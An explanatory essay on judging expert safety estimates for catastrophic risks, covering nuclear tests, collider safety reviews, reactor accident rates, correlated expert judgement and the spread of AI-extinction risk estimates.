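The calculated yield of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, was wrong because the model behind it was incomplete. The designers at Los Alamos, leading specialists who knew the experiment was dangerous, predicted 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and their model left out the reactions of one of them, lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. A later bomb in the same series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11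 megatons, about three times the prediction, because of the same mistake.

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. About 1% to 2% of the drug doses given in hospitals are wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Physics may have a lower rate, but a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw therefore seems too low for most reports.

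### Doubt that can't be removed

One objection is that an undiscovered mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for most estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The reverse is true of very high estimates. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Yampolskiy's case for a 99.99% chance of AI catastrophe is unsound, and would put the risk at 10% if it were, they should lower their estimate from 99.99% to about 91%.

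Another objection is that some doubt will always remain, because any argument might be flawed. This is true, but a second argument can make the doubt much smaller. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rely on the same assumption, and it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 2,000, so the second argument at best halves the doubt.

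Extra reviews can also add less protection than expected. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson describes how a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider broke apart during a test in 2007. The designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and reviewers missed the error in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing the error, the chance of all four missing it would be 1 in 10,000, so it is much more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot.

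Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported probabilities at face value. A reader would then give 90% weight to the reported one in a billion and 10% weight to one in a million. The combined probability is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### Igniting the atmosphere

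During the Second World War, physicists first seriously considered whether an experiment might end life on Earth. Some of those working on the atomic bomb worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction between nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. In 1946, the year after the first test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case against this in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, and concluded that the reaction would not sustain itself.

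In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) writes that the report contains no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which a reader could derive one. The report does acknowledge a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than its analysis allowed for, and it recommends further work. In the formula's terms, it treats P(X | A) as practically zero but acknowledges that P(not A) is not negligible.

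The well-known figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure had turned out slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. He suspects that Compton did say it, since Compton apparently never corrected the story. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

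If Compton meant what Buck reported, he was prepared to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, given a world population of roughly 2.3 billion. But the story isn't evidence of how large the risk was. The physics in LA-602 is much better evidence, although Castle Bravo shows that bomb designers at the same laboratory could overlook an important reaction.

### Using the Moon as evidence

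In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) recounts how a reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster implausible, but the press took an interest.

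Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to write a report. They argued on theoretical grounds that dangerous strangelets were very unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could produce a dangerous strangelet, one would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar argument based on how often stars explode.

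Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, showed that these arguments still need theoretical assumptions, even though they seem to avoid the theory of strange matter. Gold nuclei are rare in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so the Brookhaven panel had to assume that collisions involving iron were similar enough to collisions between gold nuclei. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei like gold can produce strangelets, the Moon's survival doesn't show that the Brookhaven collisions are safe. The CERN argument assumed that a strangelet formed in space would last long enough to reach a star. A strangelet that lasted a year would not reach one but could still destroy the Earth.

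### "A comfortable margin of error"

The Brookhaven panel also misinterpreted its own numbers. On one set of assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that RHIC had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The panel said this left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. American regulators often act when a substance has a one in a million chance of killing a single person.

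Kent has a plausible guess at how four able physicists made this mistake. They calculated that if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would have survived them all is practically zero, which sounds extremely reassuring. But it rules out only a near-certain catastrophe, and the evidence against smaller risks is much weaker:

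| Chance that RHIC destroys the Earth | Average number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Near certainty | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The CERN physicists made a different mistake when they calculated that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million per year and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were that high, running it for so long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven panel then described the CERN limit as 100 million times lower than safety required, but a risk 100 million times higher than this limit would probably destroy the Earth within about five years.

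After Kent pointed out the problems, the Brookhaven panel revised its report. It refined the calculation, which lowered the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and removed the word "comfortable". It also said it was not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable, and conceded that the limits might not hold if strangelets had certain unlucky properties. The revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) still concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original report. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

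None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. A limit of 1 in 100,000 means only that the Moon's survival can't rule out a risk that large. Kent says that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. The mistakes mainly concerned what the probabilities implied for safety, so an outsider could still have trusted the physicists about quarks.

Kent's paper, which was about other people's errors, also contained an error. It gave the Brookhaven panel's original limit as 1 in 5,000, twice the correct figure, and Johnson (2009), a law professor, repeated the error in *The Black Hole Case*. Some years later, Johnson tried to derive the number and couldn't. He asked Kent, who published a correction in 2015, more than a decade after the paper appeared.

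In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in the safety case. It had ignored the anthropic shadow, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Their limit was lower than CERN's, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always make the danger look worse.

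Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times CERN's limit on the yearly risk. Not every error would matter, but the 0.3% deserves much more attention than the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion.

### Changing arguments for the LHC

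The LHC, which CERN started up in 2008, reaches much higher energies than RHIC. In 1999, the Brookhaven panel had said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two groups of theorists calculated that the LHC could make one if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN report in 2003 accepted this but said such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, co-wrote a paper that called its existence an open question. He later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

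CERN then wanted an argument that would work even if black holes did not evaporate. The Earth's survival was not enough evidence, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the planet, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated how fast it would grow. In some cases it would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth has left, but with one extra dimension it might take only 300,000 years. For the faster cases, they turned to white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray. They identified eight whose survival showed that such black holes could not be dangerous.

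Johnson sees this history as a series of confident assurances that physicists quietly abandoned when the theory changed. This account is a good reason to discount the physicists' confidence, but it overstates how far they retreated. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's safety group still expected any black holes to evaporate before reaching the walls of the detector. The white dwarfs provided an additional argument, which was valuable because it doesn't depend on Hawking radiation. It could still fail for other reasons. For example, the data on five of the eight stars came from a single paper.

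The claims of safety also became stronger as they passed through CERN, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was no risk "of any significance". The safety group, which relied on their work, said that black holes presented no conceivable danger. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the group's report excluded any possibility of danger. The original analysis is therefore a better guide for outsiders to how confident the specialists are than the institution's summary.

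Ord and colleagues praised the LHC analysis for combining several arguments, but did not think it settled the matter. They imagined a society willing to accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. At least for black holes, there is such an argument. Even if the safety case were flawed, a disaster would still require space to have hidden dimensions of the right kind, and a black hole would have to form, survive, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. One can reasonably think this much less likely than 0.15%, although that is a judgement.

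### Who did the assessing

The people who assessed the colliders belonged to the community that wanted to use them. Johnson reports that three of the four members of the Brookhaven panel planned to run experiments at RHIC. The other RHIC assessment came from CERN, which was planning similar collisions. CERN called its 2003 panel independent, although one of the six members worked there.

By 2008 the safety assessors were even less separate from the laboratory. Johnson identifies all five members of the LHC safety group as physicists from CERN's theory division. One of them was Mangano, and the group based its conclusion about black holes on his paper with Giddings. Giddings worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position. Johnson compares this to a drug company relying on its own employees to declare a new drug safe.

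More detached assessors would have been hard to find, because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN and many of the rest know people who do. Those who understood the question best also had the most to lose if the collider was found to be unsafe, and they may have been readier than other people to accept a small risk of destroying the Earth for the sake of the research. Johnson reports that John Ellis, a member of the LHC safety group, said in 2010 that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion". He may have meant only that the cosmic-ray argument was already overwhelming. But if the assessors would have declared the collider safe whatever they found, their declaration is not evidence that it was safe.

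Johnson wants courts to be able to question the assessors, though he does not think the LHC is likely to destroy the world and takes no position on whether it should run. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed having one team assess the risk as objectively as possible while another tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. Kent's work on RHIC is some evidence that this would help, since he set out to find flaws and found several. CERN gave him financial support for the 2003 paper, which suggests that critics don't need to be complete outsiders as long as they are free to publish unwelcome results.

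### Checking the estimate for nuclear reactors

Colliders have never caused a catastrophe, so nobody can compare the calculated risk with a record of accidents. Nuclear reactors, like the Space Shuttle, have had enough accidents for a rough comparison. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once every 20,000 years of operation.

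The study broke each possible accident into steps because there had been too few accidents to count. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, and each of two backup systems fails 1 time in 100. If the backups fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core will melt once in a million years. But suppose that, 1 time in 1,000, whatever stops the normal cooling also disables both backups. The core will then melt about once in 90,000 years, or eleven times as often. An analyst who overlooks that common cause will underestimate the risk even if every other number is right.

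In 1978, a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It approved of the general method and couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had "greatly understated" how uncertain they were. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted.

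The world's power reactors have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). At the study's rate, they should have had about one core melt. There have been three major accidents:

| Accident | Reactors whose cores melted |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | 1 |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | 1 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 | 3 |

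That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core in about 4,000. The number of accidents is the fairer measure, because the three reactors at Fukushima melted after the same tsunami flooded their backup power supplies. If the study's rate were right for every reactor, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. This suggests the estimate was too low but doesn't prove it.

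The comparison is also imperfect. The study analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt over that period would be about 22%, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. Operators made changes after each accident, so the average rate since the 1970s may not apply today. Counting less severe damage, such as the melting of some fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would raise the total.

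Ord and colleagues' formula shows how a careful study could underestimate a risk by a factor of about three. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the analysts had missed something important, and that if they had, a core would melt once in 1,000 reactor-years. The overall rate would then be about one in 6,900, close to the actual record of accidents. These numbers benefit from hindsight, but a sceptical reader in 1975 could reasonably have chosen similar ones.

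The study also estimated that 100 reactors had about a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would quickly kill 1,000 or more people. The accident record is still too short to test that figure. The figure depends on the core-melt estimate, which was probably too low, and on further assumptions about the containment building, the weather and the evacuation. An outsider should therefore trust it considerably less than the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 years.

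## What agreement among experts shows

An outsider who can't check a safety calculation can still count how many experts accept it. This agreement is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and it is extremely strong under the right conditions. A theorem about juries identifies those conditions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that settle a question with two possible answers by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that the members' judgements are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

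Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time. With three judges, there is a 21.6% chance that all of them are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. In a group of 11, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101, about 98%. The group must be much larger if each judge is only slightly better than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, for the majority to be right more than 80% of the time, a group needs 17 members if each is right 60% of the time, but 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time.

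Adding judges makes a majority verdict less reliable if each judge is more often wrong than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 only about 2%. Few experts are wrong about most things in their field, but a whole group can be wrong about one kind of question. Before the Castle Bravo test, a hundred more bomb designers using the model that left out lithium-7 would have produced a larger majority for the wrong yield.

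### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Experts' judgements are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a secret ballot, which stops voters from copying each other, doesn't make their votes independent. Jurors who all heard the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence that every judge sees points the right way in three cases out of four, and each judge is then right 70% of the time. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading, and each is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a large group does much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts:

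| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Shared evidence, each right 60% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

No number of extra judges can raise the last figure above 75%, because a large majority nearly always goes where the evidence points.

Experts on catastrophic risk usually give numbers instead of votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent experts a group with correlated errors is worth. If every expert is equally accurate, the formula is:

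effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of n correlated estimates has error variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, and the average of m independent estimates has error variance v / m. The formula for the effective number comes from setting these equal and solving for m.

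If the correlation between experts' errors is r = 0.3, the average of 100 experts' estimates is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones. The figure for 1,000 experts is also about 3.3, because the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/r. If a typical expert's estimate is off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent estimates will typically be off by 1 point, but the average of 100 correlated estimates will be off by about 5.5. Averaging cancels experts' separate mistakes but not their shared ones, and no other pooling rule can reliably remove a shared error of unknown direction.

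Nobody has measured r, the correlation between experts' errors, for forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes, since that would require knowing the right answers. Measurements from other fields suggest it could be large. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of annual page sales had an average correlation of 0.60. They also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate r because they compare experts' opinions rather than their errors, and two perfect forecasters would always agree without sharing any errors.

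*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine AI systems on questions with known answers. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine systems were wrong on 51 questions, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. The result suggests that when several chatbots agree about AI risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number implies.

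Experts may make the same mistakes because they often have similar training, use the same data and models, and read one another's work. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, agreement between experts depends most on how strongly the pieces of evidence are correlated. Two experts who weigh the evidence quite differently will still reach similar conclusions if all of it points the same way.

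Agreement that experts reach after discussion is weaker evidence for an outsider than the same agreement beforehand, although discussion can also correct misunderstandings. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites research in which people who saw others' predictions made more similar predictions themselves, and the group's accuracy could fall.

### Followers who add nothing

An extreme case of dependence is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman argues that a novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. Goldman extends the point to less faithful copiers he calls "non-discriminating reflectors", who are just as likely to agree with another expert when that expert is wrong as when that expert is right.

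The likelihood ratio shows why such a person's agreement is worthless. In the earlier example, one expert's warning had a ratio of 8 and raised an outsider's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 30%. Now a second expert repeats the warning. What his agreement is worth depends on how he arrived at it:

- If he repeats her warnings 80% of the time whether or not they are correct, his ratio is 80/80, or 1, and the estimate stays at 30%.
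- If he checks her reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time when she is right and 45% when she is wrong, his ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to about 46%.
- If he investigates independently and is as good a judge as she is, his ratio is 8 and the estimate rises to about 77%.

A second expert doesn't need to work out the answer independently for his agreement to count. Goldman says the second expert can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections she missed and agree only after answering them.

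Jennifer Lackey objects to the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates Lackey's argument with a student, Chad, who copies a logic answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad first checked that Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, and she thinks it gives their shared answer extra support. If Chad would have copied anybody, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality and sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

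Lackey is right that a careful follower provides some evidence, but this is compatible with Goldman's account. Someone who checks a source before trusting it is more likely to follow a good source than a bad one, so he isn't a non-discriminating reflector. This happened in the 2022 tournament, where some experts took their forecasts from Ord's *The Precipice*. Their agreement with Ord is evidence that informed readers found him credible, but it supports his estimates much less than if each had worked out a similar figure alone.

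Barnett also shows that irrationality can't explain every case in which a larger group's opinion counts for no more than a smaller one's. Suppose millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while one woman uses its head movements. Everyone is rational and applies their method correctly, and both methods are right 90% of the time. If she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method.

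Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. An outsider can use a rough version of this test. If they could have guessed a specialist's view of AI risk from her employer and friends, hearing it should change their mind very little.

### How people choose their field

Experts can also agree because of who chooses to enter their field. People who fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers, and people who don't fear it are more likely to build it.

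Suppose 1,000 students learn about a new technology, and 100 of them think it could be catastrophic. Fifty of these worried students go into safety research, along with 10 of the other 900. Ten worried students and 290 unworried ones join companies that build the technology. If nobody learns anything new about the risk after that, 83% of the safety researchers will say the technology could be catastrophic, and 97% of the builders will say it couldn't. Each group will be close to a consensus because of who chose to join it.

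Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The question was worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime, but those differences probably explain only part of the tenfold gap.

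Selection doesn't always make builders complacent, because some people build AI out of fear of what will happen if others build it first. Anthropic's founders have long warned of extreme risks, so at least one company's staff may be more worried than AI researchers in general.

Surveys add a further selection effect, because people choose whether to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from more than a decade earlier, in which one conference speaker refused to take part, calling it "such a biased questionnaire". The organisers tried to check for a selection effect by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied, and three then did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to settle the matter.

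The most informative experts are those whose views didn't determine their choice of field. In the example with the students, these include the 10 unworried people who went into safety research. If eight of them became worried after studying the evidence, that would be stronger evidence of danger than the views of the 50 who were worried from the start. Builders who became alarmed and safety researchers who became less alarmed are informative for the same reason, though people also drift towards the views of their colleagues. An outsider should therefore ask what changed an expert's mind, and give more weight to a change prompted by an experiment than to one that followed a move to new colleagues.

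### Who the experts on AI risk are

Some people argue that agreement about AI risk can't mean much because the subject has no settled body of experts. One way to test this is to draw up the list of experts in several reasonable ways and see whether the experts' answer changes. University astronomers, observatory staff and almanac writers, for example, would all give the same date for the next eclipse.

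AI risk fails this test. The gap between the 2022 tournament and the broader LEAP panel suggests that the estimate depends partly on whom the organisers ask. Organisers also set very different standards for expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 "AI experts", including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. A year of professional machine learning experience was enough to qualify.

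Better lists of experts wouldn't produce agreement, because members of each group disagree with one another, as the wide range of answers in Grace and colleagues' survey shows. A newspaper's report of what "the experts" think therefore depends partly on whom the organisers invited and partly on how they summarised the answers.

The claim is much less convincing for narrower technical questions, which do have recognised specialists. If these specialists agree after running their own tests, an outsider should take that agreement seriously.

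### Consensus, medians and open letters

Journalists sometimes use "consensus" for three different things: a conclusion that has survived testing, the median answer in a survey, and a list of signatures.

Geologists agree that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because several radioactive elements, which decay at different rates, give consistent ages. If one method were badly wrong, its results would conflict with the others. A geologist who overturned the accepted age would also become famous, so geologists have had good reason to look for mistakes. The methods are unlikely to share an error, which comes close to the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

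A survey median involves no such test. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the mean answer to the broad question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave much higher figures. The median can be a view that few respondents hold. A well-run survey does at least record disagreement and report how many people were asked and how many replied.

The organisers of an open letter write the text, and only people who accept it sign. Suppose 100,000 people are qualified to sign a letter and 98% of them reject its claim. The other 2,000 could still supply a thousand signatures. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that most experts accept the claim. The number of signatures is more informative when the organisers approach a group with a fixed membership. If 300 of a society's 500 members sign, most of the society endorses the letter.

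In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, among the signatories.

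The 2023 statement on AI risk is very good evidence that some serious AI researchers worry about extinction. A few signatures from leading researchers were enough to show this, and hundreds more added little. But the statement gave no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 50% could sign, and so could someone who thought it was 0.1%, which is still about 8 million expected deaths. The signatories agreed that the risk deserved attention, but their estimates of its size could have differed by a factor of 500.

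On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published a second statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

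The signatories include Yampolskiy and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who both consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. They also include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement of "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

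By Barnett's test, this agreement should count for more than a letter signed only by safety researchers, because nobody could have predicted Verdon's signature from Soares's. The agreement makes it less likely that the criticism of Anthropic comes from a single school of thought. But it can't show that the signatories agree about the danger from AI, because people can accept the same words for different reasons. A safety researcher may call a company unsafe because its systems could kill everyone, while an accelerationist may think the danger is one company gaining too much power. The statement is consistent with both views and doesn't estimate either risk.

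The total is also weak evidence of expert opinion. Anyone can sign through a form on the website, and the names displayed there include mathematicians, lawyers, a former prime minister of Nepal and the author of *Chocolat*. Some of them are well placed to judge a company's conduct, but few have studied whether its AI systems are safe. They all endorsed one organisation's text, so a thousand people would share any factual mistake in it.

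Outsiders can check some of the charges without relying on signatures. For example, Constantin reports that the center accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Comparing the old policy with the new one would provide better evidence for or against this charge than more signatures would.

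## What to believe when specialists disagree

When specialists disagree about a catastrophic risk, an outsider can suspend judgement, average their estimates, or try to work out which side is better placed to know. These approaches can lead to different decisions about the same risk.

### Huemer's case for suspending judgement

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Michael Huemer argues that people should believe what most experts believe when the experts largely agree, and suspend judgement when they don't. Either way, he thinks ordinary people shouldn't try to settle a public controversy by weighing the arguments themselves. Nobody would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself, yet professors routinely tell students to think through abortion or gun control for themselves.

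Experts are intelligent, know the evidence and have spent years on the question. Huemer argues that if they still can't agree, a typical expert is probably not reliable on it, and someone who has read about it for a weekend is unlikely to do better. Worsnip finds this a powerful argument. He adds that picking the experts who hold the view one already wanted to hold is motivated reasoning.

Huemer anticipates the objection that, because most philosophers recommend critical thinking, a reader who followed his rule would have to reject his paper. He replies that he is writing for the philosophers, who must judge the argument on its merits before anyone else can defer to them. He also allows an exception for questions that aren't especially hard but that many experts, perhaps because of bias, have never seriously tried to answer. Ordinary people can be biased too, so an outsider needs some reason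 to think that the experts are more biased.

The rule that outsiders should suspend judgement when experts disagree is too crude for probabilities, because it ignores what the experts still agree on. Experts who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may still agree that the chance is above one in a million and below 90%, or agree about several of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe.

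### A decision implies a probability

A minister who suspends judgement still has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, and the probability of the loss is p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth its cost if p × L is greater than C, which means:

p > C / L

If screening orders for synthetic DNA cost £2 billion and would prevent a pandemic costing £400 billion, it would be worth paying for whenever the probability of that pandemic was above 0.5%. Even if a minister has no number in mind, her decision to fund or reject screening implies a judgement about whether the probability is above or below 0.5%.

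Most precautions only reduce a risk. If screening would prevent a quarter of such pandemics, the threshold would be C / (0.25 × L), or 2%. C should also include any dangers the precaution creates. Some people would spend more to avoid extinction than the formula would justify, which lowers their threshold but doesn't remove it. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision that carries risk, because the catastrophe might happen in the meantime.

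A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die. You know that at least one side has a star and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, so a single probability may not be the best way to express it. If a bet on the star is worth taking at any chance above 1/10, you can take it without learning more about the die, but if it is worth taking only above 1/2, you can't yet tell whether to take it.

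### Averaging two camps

Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that averaging their estimates is difficult. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters had failed to converge. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, including AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%.

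Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. The mean of those two figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%, so the choice of averaging method could again decide whether a precaution seems worthwhile. The result also depends on who is invited. If the organisers had invited 20 sceptics and two concerned participants, and each had given their group's median, the mean would have been about 1.9%.

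Theory gives us a reason to expect people who disagree to move toward agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from identical probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes doubts about applying this to real disputes, especially the assumption of identical starting points. An outsider who has no reason to trust either camp more can reasonably fall back on averaging their estimates. To do better than the average, the outsider needs some idea of why the camps disagree.

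### What eight weeks of argument changed

The 2023 participants barely persuaded each other. The sceptics' median estimate of AI risk started at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. At the end, the sceptics' highest estimate was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%.

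Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

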